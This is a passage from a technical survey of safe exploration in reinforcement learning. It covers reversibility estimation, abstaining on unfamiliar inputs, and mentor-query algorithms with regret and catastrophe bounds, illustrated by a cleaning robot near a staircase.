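But a robot can achieve "zero violation" and still have accidents, because the limit applies to the expected cost. If it stays within 0.01 in all of 10,000 episodes, it may still fall about 100 times. Liaw and Plaut point out that such work generally relies on a known amount of slack and a bounded cost per step, which let the agent explore aggressively with some probability. In the example, the robot could follow a completely unknown policy in about 0.8% of episodes and stay within the limit even if that policy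 always led to a fall. A designer cannot solve this by setting τ to zero, because costs are never negative and no policy could then be strictly below the limit.

Each episode also begins with a reset, so someone or something has to carry the robot back upstairs. For an agent that knows only that a safe policy exists, Liu and colleagues give a second algorithm that keeps total violation below a fixed bound over any number of episodes. In this total, very safe episodes offset unsafe ones. Offsetting makes sense for a budget of minor damage, but not for a mistake that no later behaviour can repair.

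### Learning which actions can be undone

An agent may also be able to learn from experience which actions are irreversible. In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network on pairs of observations from the same run to predict which came first. A room can go from tidy to messy or from messy to tidy, but a vase is always whole before it is broken. If the network is very confident about the order, the step between the two observations is probably hard to undo.

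Grinsztajn and colleagues estimate the probability that the earlier situation comes up again after the later one. The estimate is near one half for a step that the agent keeps undoing and near zero for one it never undoes. They prove that it is at least half the true probability of return under the policy that produced the data, so an estimate of 5% means that this policy returns at most 10% of the time. Another policy might return more often, because an agent that never goes back makes a reversible step look permanent. They therefore assume that the agent's behaviour varies and changes during training.

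One method uses the estimate to penalise steps that look irreversible, while still allowing them if the reward is high enough. This improved an agent's performance on 1,000 levels of Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player can get boxes permanently stuck. A stricter method rejects any action whose estimated reversibility is too low and has the agent choose again. In a small grid world where walking on the grass ruins it, an agent with this filter learned to reach its goal without ever stepping on the grass. The filter also let an agent that otherwise acted at random balance a pole on a cart seemingly indefinitely, in trials capped at 50,000 steps. The best conventionally trained agent in the comparison managed at most 2,801 steps.

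Both filters had learned from recordings of a random policy, which dropped the pole after about 20 steps on average and walked on the grass. The new agents avoided these mistakes because the random policy had already made them. Recording such mistakes is easy in a simulator, but training a filter for a real staircase would require real falls. The method also does not distinguish harmful irreversible changes from useful ones, and a robot that refused every irreversible step would refuse even to use up a dust bag.

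*Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises this method because its network compares only observations within a fixed time window, which can miss ways back that take longer, and because it uses a single threshold for every state and action. The paper replaces the network with an estimate that the agent updates as it acts, and adds an explicit rollback operation. Rollback is straightforward in software that saves its earlier states, but a robot at the foot of the stairs has no saved state to restore.

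### Making the mistakes somewhere else

Simulation, recorded data and pretraining all move dangerous trials out of the place where the agent will work. A simulated robot can fall ten thousand times without damage, but how useful its lessons are depends on how closely the simulated house matches the real one. The two Mars experiments show how much can depend on detail. Moldovan and Abbeel smoothed the height data and divided the terrain into squares 20 metres wide, which could hide a trench two metres across. Turchetta and colleagues used one-metre squares, but they had to tune their model's settings to get both safety and good coverage, and a rover with only one attempt on unknown ground can't repeat the trip with better settings.

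Recorded data have to include the dangers that matter, and rare disasters may never have been recorded. Pretraining gives the agent a policy that already works in familiar situations, so it needs less trial and error, but the agent may behave unpredictably in situations unlike its training data. A designer can address this by having the agent use the policy only where it is likely to work and do nothing elsewhere.

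### Abstaining from unfamiliar cases

Liaw and Plaut (AISTATS 2026) analyse this option in the same model they used for their impossibility proof. Abstaining yields 0, while committing yields at most 1 but can lose any amount. The origin represents a fully familiar input on which the policy does well, and inputs farther from it are less familiar. L again limits how fast the reward for committing changes with distance.

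Many standard algorithms begin by trying each action once, which can be disastrous here. If the reward for committing is 1 − L × distance, and extreme inputs are common enough that the average distance is infinite, then the expected loss from the first commitment is also infinite. An agent must therefore check how unfamiliar the input is before it experiments.

The algorithm of Liaw and Plaut draws a trusted region around the origin, with a radius of ln T for a run of T steps. Outside this region the agent always abstains. It divides the inside into small cubes, or bins, and keeps the average reward it has received from committing in each. It stops committing in a bin for good once

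average reward + margin of error + largest possible variation within the bin < 0.

Inside the region, the agent commits whenever an input falls in that bin, and it stops only when the evidence shows that committing does harm.

Suppose T = 10,000, L = 1 and each input is a single number. The trusted radius is then about 9.2, and the agent divides the region into about 400 bins, each 0.046 wide. If the average reward in a bin is −2 and the margin of error is 1.5, the sum is about −0.45, and the agent abandons the bin. One bad commitment inside the region loses at most about 9 points, which is a tolerable loss over 10,000 steps. An input at distance 5,000 might lose the agent 5,000 points, so the agent does not test it.

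Liaw and Plaut prove that if the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, expected regret is at most of the order of

(L + σ²) · T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · ν̄(ln T).

Here n is the dimension of the input, σ² measures the noise in the rewards, and ν̄(r) is the probability that an input lies at distance r or more. The first term is the loss from learning inside the region. The second counts the steps outside it, where abstaining gives up at most 1 point per step. As T grows, the region expands to include nearly all inputs, so the average loss per step tends to zero.

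This can take a very long time. With one-dimensional inputs, and with L + σ² and the bound's unstated constant factor both equal to 1, the first term is about 1.9 million after a million steps, while an agent that always abstained would lose at most a million. The bound drops below the maximum loss from always abstaining only after tens of millions of steps, and it takes even longer with more dimensions. The second term can also shrink slowly. If the probability of an input beyond distance r is about 1/r, the agent abstains on about 7% of inputs in a run of a million steps and 3.6% in a run of a trillion.

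If every input is at distance T, ν̄(ln T) equals 1 and the bound grows in proportion to T. No other algorithm can avoid this, because an agent cannot tell whether committing yields 1 or 1 − LT until it commits. If the two are equally likely and q is the probability that the agent ever commits, average regret is at least

½ · [q · (LT − 1) + (1 − q) · T],

which grows in proportion to T whatever q is.

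Liaw and Plaut also ran simulations of up to 500,000 steps with one-dimensional inputs. When extreme inputs were common and committing on them was harmful, a standard algorithm incurred huge losses, while the cautious one learned where to commit. When extreme inputs were rare, the standard algorithm also did well. They present these simulations as illustrations, not a rigorous test.

The model leaves out some of the difficulties a cleaning robot faces in a house. The agent's actions do not affect its next input, so there are no traps, and any single finite loss becomes negligible over a long enough run. The algorithm must also be given L, and the distance between inputs has to reflect danger. A rug that hangs over the top stair may look very similar to ordinary floor, and a robot that relies on the resemblance will drive onto it. Abstaining must also be harmless, which it is not for an agent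 flying a helicopter.

Liaw and Plaut suggest that an agent abstain when no mentor is available or when help will come only later. Without help, the agent learns very little about unfamiliar inputs. Extending a run from a thousand steps to a million only doubles the radius of the trusted region, and outside that region the agent gives up every reward it might have earned.

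## When does asking a mentor make learning provably safe?

In the Heaven or Hell problem, an agent with a mentor can ask which of the two doors to take, but it saves the mentor work only if it sometimes acts without asking. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) proved when an agent can ask less and less often and still be almost as safe as its mentor. Their proof requires that the mentor's answer in one situation is a good guide to very similar situations, and that the mentor's policy comes from a set of policies simple enough to learn.

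### Survival as the score

At each step the agent observes an input, such as the robot's position on the landing. It then either chooses an action itself or queries the mentor, in which case it sees the mentor's action for that input and takes it. The payoff μ_t(x_t, y_t) of action y_t at input x_t lies between 0 and 1. It is the probability that step t passes without a catastrophe, given that none has happened before. The agent's chance of getting through all T steps is therefore the product

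μ₁(x₁, y₁) · μ₂(x₂, y₂) · … · μ_T(x_T, y_T).

If driving along the top stair carries a 0.1% risk of falling at each step, the payoff for each step is 0.999. After 1,000 steps, the robot has only a 37% chance of still being upstairs.

The agent never observes these payoffs. After a safe step, the robot knows that it did not fall, but not whether the risk was zero or one in a thousand. It might notice a near miss, but it still wouldn't know the exact probability of a fall, so it learns only from the mentor's answers. In the hardest version of the problem, an adversary chooses each new input and payoff function after seeing everything the agent has done.

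Regret compares the agent with the mentor on the same inputs:

R_T = log(product of the mentor's payoffs) − log(product of the agent's payoffs).

If the mentor would survive with probability 99% and the agent with probability 96%, regret is about 0.03. Comparing the logarithms of the two probabilities is stricter than subtracting the probabilities directly, because over a very long run both may be close to zero, which makes their difference close to zero even if the agent is far more reckless than the mentor. When all payoffs are close to 1, regret is nearly equal to the sum of the extra risks the agent takes.

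### Why the total risk has to vanish

The classical theory requires only that average regret per step go to zero, which is too weak when mistakes can be irreversible. Suppose the robot's extra risk of destruction at each step is 1/√T in a run of T steps. This risk shrinks as runs get longer, from 1% per step in a run of 10,000 steps to 0.1% in a run of a million. But the robot's chance of surviving the shorter run is about 1 in 10⁴⁴, and its chance of surviving the longer one is even smaller.

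Plaut and colleagues therefore require total regret to go to zero, which means the average risk per step must shrink faster than 1/T. If it shrinks like T^(−5/4), for example, the total extra risk is about 10% over 10,000 steps and 3% over a million.

A longer run can be safer in total, even though risk only accumulates as a run goes on, because the designer sets the agent's caution based on the run's planned length. From its first step, a robot set up for a million steps treats fewer situations as familiar than one set up for 10,000.

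### Reusing an answer in similar situations

An agent that asks less often must apply old answers to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues call the assumption that allows this *local generalization*. For any two inputs x and x′,

|μ_t(x, π^m(x)) − μ_t(x, π^m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

Here π^m(x) is the mentor's action at x, ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the inputs, and L is a constant. The left side is the difference in safety between taking the action the mentor would choose at x and taking the action the mentor chose at x′, when the agent is at x. Suppose the owner told the robot to drive on when it was 40 cm from the stairs, and it is now 38 cm away. If L is 0.001 per centimetre, following the old answer is at most 0.2 percentage points riskier than asking again and following the new one.

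Plaut and colleagues illustrate the assumption with X-rays. If a doctor says a 3 mm spot is harmless, a 3.1 mm spot with the same density and location is probably harmless too. If the danger rose abruptly above 3 mm, the assumption could fail for a description that recorded size as a single number. A better description would place the two spots far apart. The agent does not have to know L or construct this description itself, but it needs a reliable measure of how far the current input is from earlier ones.

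Some assumption of this kind is necessary. If any departure from the mentor's action were immediately fatal, the agent would have to predict the mentor perfectly at every step where it did not ask for help. Plaut and colleagues prove that no agent can do this while its rate of queries falls to zero, even when the mentor's policy is simple.

### Too few questions

Local generalization alone does not guarantee safety. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an algorithm's number of queries grows more slowly than T, its worst-case chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to zero as T grows. This holds even when the mentor is perfectly safe, and even if the agent knows L and the whole sequence of inputs in advance.

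The inputs in the proof are random numbers between 0 and 1, like positions along a narrow landing where the robot can keep left or right. Plaut and colleagues divide the interval into f equal sections. In each section, one action is safe throughout. The other is safe at the ends of the section, but its risk rises to L/(2f) in the middle. Because both actions are safe at the ends, the action that is safe throughout can change from section to section in any pattern without violating local generalization. The mentor's answer in one section therefore gives no information about any other.

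Suppose L = 1 and the robot asks 10,000 questions in a run of a million steps. It then never asks about at least 10,000 of the 20,000 sections. About half a million steps fall in these sections, and there the robot has to guess. It guesses wrong about half the time, and each wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 80,000. Over 250,000 wrong guesses, the risks add up to about 3.1, so the robot's chance of survival is about e^(−3.1), or 4%. In a run of a billion steps with a million queries, the same calculation gives a chance of survival of less than one in a trillion.

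The proof sets the number of sections between the number of queries and the number of steps, T, which is always possible in a long enough run if queries grow more slowly than T. If there were far fewer sections than queries, the robot could ask once in each and know the safe side everywhere. If there were as many sections as steps, each wrong action would be nearly harmless, and the robot would survive with probability at least about e^(−L/2) (61% for L = 1) even if it guessed wrong every time.

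### Policies simple enough to learn

The mentor in this proof follows no pattern, so the agent must ask in every section to learn the policy. Real mentors usually follow simpler rules. Learning theorists measure the simplicity of a set of policies in two ways, and the basic form of each assumes only two actions.

The *VC dimension* is the largest number of inputs for which the set contains a policy for every possible combination of answers. Suppose the owner's rule is to drive on if the stairs are more than c centimetres away and otherwise turn back, but the robot does not know c. At a single position, some values of c tell the robot to drive on and others tell it to turn back. No value of c tells it to turn back at the farther of two positions and drive on at the nearer one, so the VC dimension is 1. On the landing with f sections, every pattern of answers is possible, so the VC dimension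 is f, which grows without limit as the runs get longer.

The *Littlestone dimension* is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on even the best learner. The adversary chooses each question after seeing the learner's previous guesses, but some policy in the set must always fit all the correct answers. For the stair rule, this number is infinite, because the adversary can ask about the midpoint of the range where c may lie, declare the guess wrong, and repeat with the half that remains. If the Littlestone dimension is finite, say d, a learner that is told the right answer after every guess can limit itself to d mistakes, however long the run.

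Plaut and colleagues prove that their algorithm is safe if the mentor's policy belongs to a known set with finite Littlestone dimension. A finite VC dimension is also enough if the inputs are "σ-smooth", meaning that no group of inputs is ever more than 1/σ times as likely as under some fixed baseline distribution. If σ is 0.1 and the baseline is uniform, an adversary can make the robot at most ten times as likely to be in a given strip of floor as it would be under the baseline, so the adversary can't always place the robot in an ever thinner strip around c.

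Either of these conditions is also enough for ordinary online learning, in which no mistake is fatal. An agent with a mentor can therefore learn anything when mistakes are catastrophic that it could learn under the same condition when mistakes are harmless, provided that local generalization holds. Plaut and colleagues left open whether a finite VC dimension is enough against an unrestricted adversary, though they showed that it is enough for some sets of policies.

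### When the agent asks

The algorithm follows a learned policy in familiar situations and asks in unfamiliar ones. Plaut and colleagues give a simpler version of it in the 2026 journal edition of *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. The agent starts with a list of candidate policies, all with equal weight, and does the following at each step:

1. It proposes an action by a weighted lottery. If the policies that would drive on have 80% of the weight, it proposes driving on with probability 80%.
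2. It searches its memory for the nearest input at which the mentor chose this same action. If that input is farther away than a threshold ε, the agent queries the mentor, follows the answer and adds it to its memory.
3. If the input is within the threshold, the agent takes the proposed action without waiting for advice.
4. With a small probability k/T, it uses a query to test its candidates, whether or not the situation is familiar. It reduces the weight of every policy that disagrees with the mentor's answer.

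The search in step 2 covers only answers that recommend the proposed action. Suppose ε is 5 cm and the robot is 20 cm from the stairs and proposes to drive on. It has stored two answers from the owner, "turn back" at 18 cm and "drive on" at 40 cm. The first is close enough but gives no reason to think driving on is safe, and the second is too far away, so the robot asks.

The agent needs the random queries in step 4 because it never sees its payoffs. Without them, it could not find out in a familiar situation that its favourite policy differs from the mentor's. In the version that Plaut and colleagues analyse, the mentor's answers to these queries only update the weights, and the agent still takes its proposed action if the situation is familiar. This simplifies the proof, but a designer would presumably let the agent follow an answer it had just received.

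### Few mistakes, each with a small risk

The random queries limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance check limits how dangerous each one can be. If the set of policies has Littlestone dimension d, a learner can make at most d mistakes on the steps where it receives an answer to a random query. These steps are a random sample of the run, so if they make up a fraction k/T of it, the expected number of mistakes over the whole run is at most d · T/k.

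Each mistake happens within distance ε of an input where the mentor chose the same action, so by local generalization it adds at most L · ε to the risk. The total extra risk is therefore at most

L · ε · d · T/k.

For n-dimensional inputs, Plaut and colleagues choose ε = T^(−1/(n+1)) and k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), which makes this total L · d · T^(−1/(2n+2)). If the VC dimension is finite, the bound also contains a logarithmic factor and a term that depends on σ.

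Suppose the input is a single number between 0 and 1, L and d are both 1, and the run has a million steps. The robot makes about 32,000 random queries and at most about 32 mistakes on average. Since ε is 0.001, each mistake adds at most 0.1% to the risk, for a total of about 3%. In a run of 100 million steps, the limit rises to 100 mistakes, but each adds at most 0.01%, so the total falls to 1%.

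The distance check also causes some queries. When the mentor confirms the proposed action, the check won't trigger another query about that action within a distance of ε of that point. In the run of a million steps, the interval has room for only about 1,000 such points for each action, or 2,000 for both. When the mentor rejects the proposal, the agent may soon have to ask again at almost the same spot, because it stored an answer for the other action. But every rejection is also a wrong prediction by the weighted lottery, and the random queries already limit those to about 32.

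### From survival to reward

A useful cleaning robot has to clean as well as avoid catastrophe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell ended their paper with the open problem of whether an agent in an MDP with traps could keep both its regret and its number of queries sublinear, in a single attempt without resets. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* shows that it can.

The proof consists of three reductions, each of which uses a solution to one problem to solve a harder one. The first turns a learner that receives the right answer at every step into one that receives it only on random queries, but makes T/k times as many mistakes. The second adds the distance check so that the learner avoids catastrophe. These two reductions together produce the algorithm above. The third shows that the same algorithm, unchanged, also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor.

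In an MDP, the agent's actions determine which states it sees next. Regret is now the difference in expected total reward between two separate runs from the same starting state, one by the mentor and one by the agent. If the mentor goes into the good rooms and the agent into the cellar, regret is T − 1.

Plaut and colleagues split this regret into two parts. "State-based regret" is the reward the agent loses because it ends up in worse states than the mentor would. It is the difference between what the mentor would earn in the mentor's states and what the mentor would earn in the agent's states. "Action-based regret" is the reward the agent loses by choosing worse actions than the mentor would in the states the agent reaches.

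To limit the first part, they apply local generalization to the transitions between states. If the robot reuses an answer from a state at distance ε, the probabilities of its next state shift by at most L · ε. Let R be the bound on total extra risk from the catastrophe problem. The shifts from all the robot's mistakes then add up to at most R, so at any later step the chance of finding the robot in a given set of states differs from the mentor's by at most R. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so being in the wrong place costs at most R points per step on average, or T · R over the whole run. If rewards also satisfy local generalization, the wrong actions add at most another R, for a total of

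(T + 1) · R.

In the earlier example, R was about 3%, so the robot loses at most about 32,000 points over a million steps. A second version of the argument does not require local generalization for rewards.

An algorithm that just kept the robot in the hallway would not satisfy the conditions of this reduction. The agent never observes payoffs, so its behavior does not depend on them, and its guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. Under one of these functions, missing the good rooms when the mentor would have entered them may be a catastrophe. The agent therefore has to match the mentor in reaching good states as well as in avoiding bad ones.

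As far as Plaut and colleagues know, this is the first guarantee of sublinear regret for MDPs that have both traps and infinitely many states. Covering infinitely many states is important because a robot in a real house never sees exactly the same state twice. With finitely many states, it could eventually ask about every one.

### How often the agent has to ask

The number of queries grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), which is sublinear for any number of dimensions n. As a share of all steps, it is T^(−1/(2n+2)). Without constant factors, this gives:

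| Dimensions of the input | Share of steps with a query in a million steps | Share in a billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 10% | 3% |
| 10 | 53% | 39% |

With ten dimensions, a robot would need 10²² steps to bring the share of steps at which it asks for help down to 10%. At a thousand steps a second, that would take more than 300 billion years. The bound on extra risk shrinks at the same rate as this share. With ten dimensions and L = d = 1, the guarantee for a million steps allows the robot to ask at about half of all steps and still run an extra risk of about 50%. A camera image has thousands of dimensions, though a good description of the scene may need far fewer.

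The exponent comes from the number of small regions needed to cover the space of inputs. Covering a line of length 1 takes ten segments of length 0.1, but covering a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 takes ten billion cubes with sides of length 0.1. The agent starts with no data and learns only from queries, so in the worst case it has to ask for help in a large share of these regions. Plaut and colleagues suggest starting with recorded data, which could make many of the questions unnecessary.

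The earlier algorithm by Plaut, Zhu and Russell has a higher bound on queries but a lower bound on extra risk. Its query bound grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). For a million steps in one dimension, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, this is 10% of steps instead of 3%, while the bound on extra risk is about 1% instead of 3%.

### Asking for a preview instead of an action

Maillard, Mann and colleagues (2019), in *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, had already studied a different kind of help. Their agent specifies a policy and requests a rollout, rather than asking what a mentor would do. A rollout is a sample of what would happen if the agent followed that policy. For example, the cleaning robot could ask what would happen if it went through the left door and then cleaned as usual. The helper doesn't need to know how to clean well, but does need a safe way to find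 out what would happen, such as an accurate simulator.

In a large class of MDPs with traps, the algorithm has regret of order √T over T steps while requesting only about log T steps of rollout. Ignoring constants, a million steps would mean a loss of 1,000 points and 14 simulated steps. The algorithm also did better in small grid worlds than R-max and UCRL, an optimistic algorithm related to UCRL2.

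These rates look far better than those in the table, but they depend on the particular MDP. Plaut and colleagues point out that the bounds of Maillard and colleagues include a parameter that roughly measures how bad an irreversible action can be. In the worst case, both regret and the number of rollouts grow in proportion to T. The analysis also assumes finitely many states, and the regret bound grows in proportion to the number of states. Kosoy's earlier guarantee for an agent with a mentor has the same two features.

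### What the guarantee assumes about the mentor

The mentor must have a fixed policy that always gives the same answer in the same state. An owner who answers carelessly late in the evening, or who changes the rule after buying a new rug, does not meet this condition. The limit of d mistakes then no longer applies, because it requires that some policy in the set fit every answer. Bounds for learners without this assumption typically grow like √T, which Plaut and colleagues note is too fast for the last reduction to give sublinear regret. The model also assumes that the mentor answers every query before the agent has to act.

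The guarantee makes the agent only as safe as its mentor. Suppose the mentor's instructions carry a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophe per step. Over a million steps, the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 22,000, and an agent that matches those odds has zero regret. Plaut and colleagues argue that any high-stakes system should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, it may be better not to use the system at all. Mentors can also be too expensive or impractical at scale, so Liaw and Plaut studied agents that abstain instead.

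The agent of Plaut and colleagues also cannot tell when the mentor is wrong. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) studies a learner that pays for experts' answers and learns to correct them. Its regret bound compares the learner with an ideal one that already knows the best available correction to each answer, and it assumes that these corrections follow a fixed linear model for each expert. But learning corrections requires evidence about where the expert went wrong, which Plaut and colleagues' agent lacks because it sees only the mentor's actions.

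### What the agent has to know

The agent must measure the distance between states perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of out-of-distribution inputs, and building one is a major open problem. With the rug over the top stair, the robot may measure that state as less than ε from ordinary floor and not ask for help. Local generalization then fails unless L is enormous, which makes the bound on extra risk useless. Plaut and colleagues suggest that later work should study detectors that make errors. The model also assumes that the agent observes the whole state, but a real robot may not see what is under the rug.

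The designer must also supply a set of policies that contains the mentor's. A small set makes learning fast but may leave out the mentor's policy. For instance, if the owner also considers the battery charge, no rule based only on distance from the stairs will fit all the owner's answers.

A larger set of policies requires more computation. For policies with VC dimension d, the 2026 algorithm first replaces the set with a finite list that approximates every policy in it to within 1/T, where T is the number of steps. The known upper bound on the length of this list is (41 · T)^d. For a million steps, the bound is 41 million policies if d = 1, but about 7 × 10²² if d = 3, and the agent has to consult their weights at every step. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly for this reason, though they point to techniques that avoid writing out the list.

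A common shortcut in machine learning is to call a routine that finds the policy with the fewest errors on the data so far. *Tradeoffs between Mistakes and ERM Oracle Calls* (2025) shows that in ordinary online learning, if a learner can access its set of policies only through such a routine, an adversary can force about 2^d mistakes instead of d, where d is the Littlestone dimension. For d = 20, that is about a million instead of 20. With so many mistakes, the distance check would have to make each one far less dangerous, and the robot would have to ask its owner far more often.

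## How do Bayesian agents decide when to hand control to a mentor?

Plaut and colleagues' algorithm asks for help when a situation is too far from those in which the mentor chose the same action. A Bayesian agent instead hands control to the mentor when the worlds it still considers plausible don't settle how dangerous or valuable its next action would be, so it doesn't need a measure of distance. Researchers have turned this idea into at least four rules.

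Suppose the cleaning robot is on the landing in front of a long rug and thinks it could be in one of two houses. In the first, to which it gives a probability of 96%, the rug lies on solid floor and leads to rooms with a value of 0.9. (Value is again the discounted average of future rewards, between 0 and 1.) In the second, the rug hangs over the top stair, and the robot would fall if it crossed and earn nothing from then on. In both houses, the robot can instead keep cleaning the near room, which has a value of 0.5. A Bayesian robot without a mentor crosses the rug despite the 4% risk of destruction, because the expected value of crossing is 0.96 × 0.9 = 0.864, which is more than 0.5.

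### Asking when an action might be a trap

Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning gives the robot a finite list of N hypotheses, each of which describes both a world and how the mentor behaves in it. The mentor must be "ε-sane", which means that they never make an irreversible mistake and that in every state they take a best action with a probability above ε. If the robot knows that the mentor sometimes takes a certain action in a certain state, it can therefore conclude that the action is not a trap there. The algorithm works as follows:

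1. At the start of each interval of T steps, the robot draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and adopts the best policy for it.
2. Before each action, the robot checks whether the mentor might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the robot acts. If not, it lets the mentor act.
3. After each step, the robot updates its probabilities, using the mentor's choice as evidence if the mentor acted. It deletes any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

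Let η be 1%. In front of the rug, the robot draws the safe house 96% of the time and wants to cross. It asks the owner because the owner would never cross in the dangerous house. If the owner crosses, the robot can rule out the dangerous house at once. Suppose that in the safe house the owner crosses half the time and cleans the near room the other half. Each time the owner chooses the near room, the dangerous house becomes more likely. Its probability is 57% after five such answers, and after 12 the robot deletes the safe house from its list.

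Deleting unlikely hypotheses lets the robot take calculated risks. If the probability of the dangerous house were 0.9%, the robot would delete that hypothesis and cross without asking. Kosoy proves that if all hypotheses start out equally likely, the chance of ever deleting the true one is at most η · (N − 1), which is 9% for ten hypotheses and an η of 1%.

The robot cannot keep asking forever, because it asks only when the mentor's choice would give it information about which hypothesis is true, and a finite list of hypotheses contains limited uncertainty. With a discount factor γ, the robot effectively plans over 1/(1 − γ) steps. Kosoy shows that regret grows as the 3/4 power of this horizon, and the number of queries as the 1/4 power. For a horizon of a million steps, that would mean losing about 32,000 points and making about 32 queries, but these figures omit a large factor that depends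 mainly on N. With ten hypotheses, four actions and an ε of 0.1, the bound on regret exceeds the total reward available for any horizon below about 32 million steps, even if the theorem's unstated constant is 1.

### Doing better than the mentor

An agent that always asked would not achieve this bound. In a problem without traps, even a mentor who acts at random is ε-sane, and an agent that copied them would lose a fixed share of the reward forever. Kosoy's robot knows how much reward each state gives, so it needs the mentor only to learn which actions are safe. It can work out the best one itself.

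In an earlier version, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the agent does not know the rewards either. In the comments, Kosoy gives an example with three actions. One is a trap, one earns nothing, and one earns 1 point each time. The mentor almost never takes the trap but chooses between the other two almost at random, slightly favoring the better one, and so earns about half the available reward. The agent watches until it can tell which action the mentor chooses most often, then repeats that action and earns nearly everything. The number of rounds it has to watch grows like the horizon to the power 2/3, which is about 10,000 rounds for a horizon of a million.

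This version requires a mentor whose most likely choice is the best action, and whose chance of taking the trap shrinks quickly as the horizon grows. Kosoy considered this a rather strong assumption, and in later work assumed only that the mentor is sane.

Sanity is enough for the finite MDPs in the 2019 theorem, but it can be too weak when reward depends on the whole history. Suppose a robot has a month to practise two skills before an exam that tests only one of them. A mentor who practises each skill half the time wastes only one day with each wrong choice, so every mistake is minor. But the robot can't learn from this mentor which skill the exam will test, and it finds out only after the month is over.

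### Asking when there is much to learn

Mentee, the agent that Cohen and colleagues proposed after proving that an agent that must try everything ends up destroyed or incapacitated, leaves exploration to a mentor. It considers every computable environment and has a second, separate set of beliefs about the mentor's policy. Most of the time, it takes the action with the highest expected reward. It asks with a probability that rises with its expected information gain, which is how much it expects its beliefs to change if it watches the mentor for a while. The probability of asking is

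Σ_m Σ_k 1/(m²(m + 1)) · min{1, (η/m) · V_{m,k}}.

Here η is a constant, unrelated to Kosoy's threshold, that sets how readily the agent asks for help. V_{m,k} is the expected information gain from watching the mentor for m steps, as the agent calculated it k steps ago. The sum includes calculations from up to m − 1 steps ago, so the probability of asking stays high long enough for the agent to see a whole m-step demonstration.

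Suppose the robot thinks the owner is equally likely to cross the rug or to clean the near room. Seeing which one the owner does gives the robot 1 bit of information about the owner. If the owner crosses, the robot also learns which house it is in, which gives it another 0.24 bits on average. Since the owner has a 50% chance of crossing, this adds 0.12 bits to the expected gain, for a total of 1.12 bits. With η = 0.1, the value Cohen and colleagues used in their experiment, the robot has only about a 6% chance of asking on its first step, and otherwise it crosses the rug.

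If the robot does ask and the owner cleans the near room, the robot learns that this owner avoids the rug. But because its beliefs about the owner and the house are separate, it does not conclude that the rug may be dangerous. It then has nothing more to learn from watching the owner there, so it crosses the rug. Kosoy's robot would have treated the owner's choice as evidence of danger.

Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee's probability of asking tends to zero and that its value eventually at least matches the mentor's. The probability tends to zero because the agent starts with finite uncertainty, and if it kept asking with at least some fixed probability, it would have to gain infinite information. They note that only Mentee's exploration is safe, since the agent may still generalise badly and destroy itself while pursuing reward. Like asymptotic optimality, the comparison with the mentor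 starts from whatever situation the agent has reached, so it leaves out earlier losses, which Kosoy's regret counts.

In their grid world with traps, the mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee let the mentor act on 6.7% of steps and earned more reward than the mentor. Part of Mentee's caution probably came from its prior, which treated an unseen square as equally likely to be empty, a wall, a source of reward or a trap. Because a trap would lose it so much reward, maximizing expected reward alone would have made it reluctant to enter unknown squares. The robot in front of the rug lacks this protection, because it assigns the danger a low probability and would lose only the reward it would otherwise have earned if it fell.

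### Planning for the worst plausible world

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) make the agent itself more cautious. Their agent collects possible worlds, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across these worlds.

With β = 95%, the robot in front of the rug considers only the safe house, because that house's 96% probability already exceeds β, and it crosses without asking. With β = 97%, it must also consider the dangerous house. Crossing then has a worst-case value of 0, so the robot cleans the near room, which is worth 0.5 in both houses.

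The agent draws a world and a mentor policy at random from its beliefs and calculates what that mentor would earn in that world. It asks for help when this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, for example one between 0 and 2. It also asks whenever its worst-case value is zero, because then every action may lead to ruin. At β = 97%, the robot has a 48% chance of drawing both the safe house and an owner who crosses. The mentor's value is then 0.9 and the robot's worst-case value is 0.5, so the robot asks when the margin is below 0.4, which happens a fifth of the time. It therefore asks on about 10% of steps and stays in the near room on the rest.

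As with Mentee, the agent's value eventually at least matches the mentor's from wherever the agent is, and its probability of asking tends to zero. But Cohen and Hutter also prove a safety result. Take any event E that has never happened, such as the robot falling down the stairs. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause it, rather than the mentor, is at most

(1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ)).

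Here w(μ) is the agent's initial probability for the true world μ. The proof uses an imaginary world that is identical to the true one until E happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. c_E is the initial probability of this imaginary world divided by that of the true one. Until E happens, both worlds produce the same observations, so no evidence can make the imaginary one less likely relative to the true one. If β is high enough to keep the imaginary world among the plausible ones, every action that causes E has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent picks another action or asks the mentor. The Try Everything lemma uses the opposite argument, in which an imaginary house that rewarded the third fall forced the robot over the edge.

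The designer doesn't have to describe E, or even think of it, as long as a program could detect it within the limits on time and memory that define the agent's set of worlds. But the agent may have to be extremely pessimistic. If w(μ) is 1% and c_E is 0.1%, keeping the risk below 1% requires a β of 99.99999%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time first, which would make the true world more probable. If w(μ) rose to 50%, a β of 99.9995% would be enough.

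Even a very pessimistic agent doesn't simply imitate its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, although heads pays 1 and tails pays 0.5. At every level of pessimism, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time. The theorems don't give the time the agent takes to match its mentor, or the number of times it asks for help before then.

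### Golden Handcuffs

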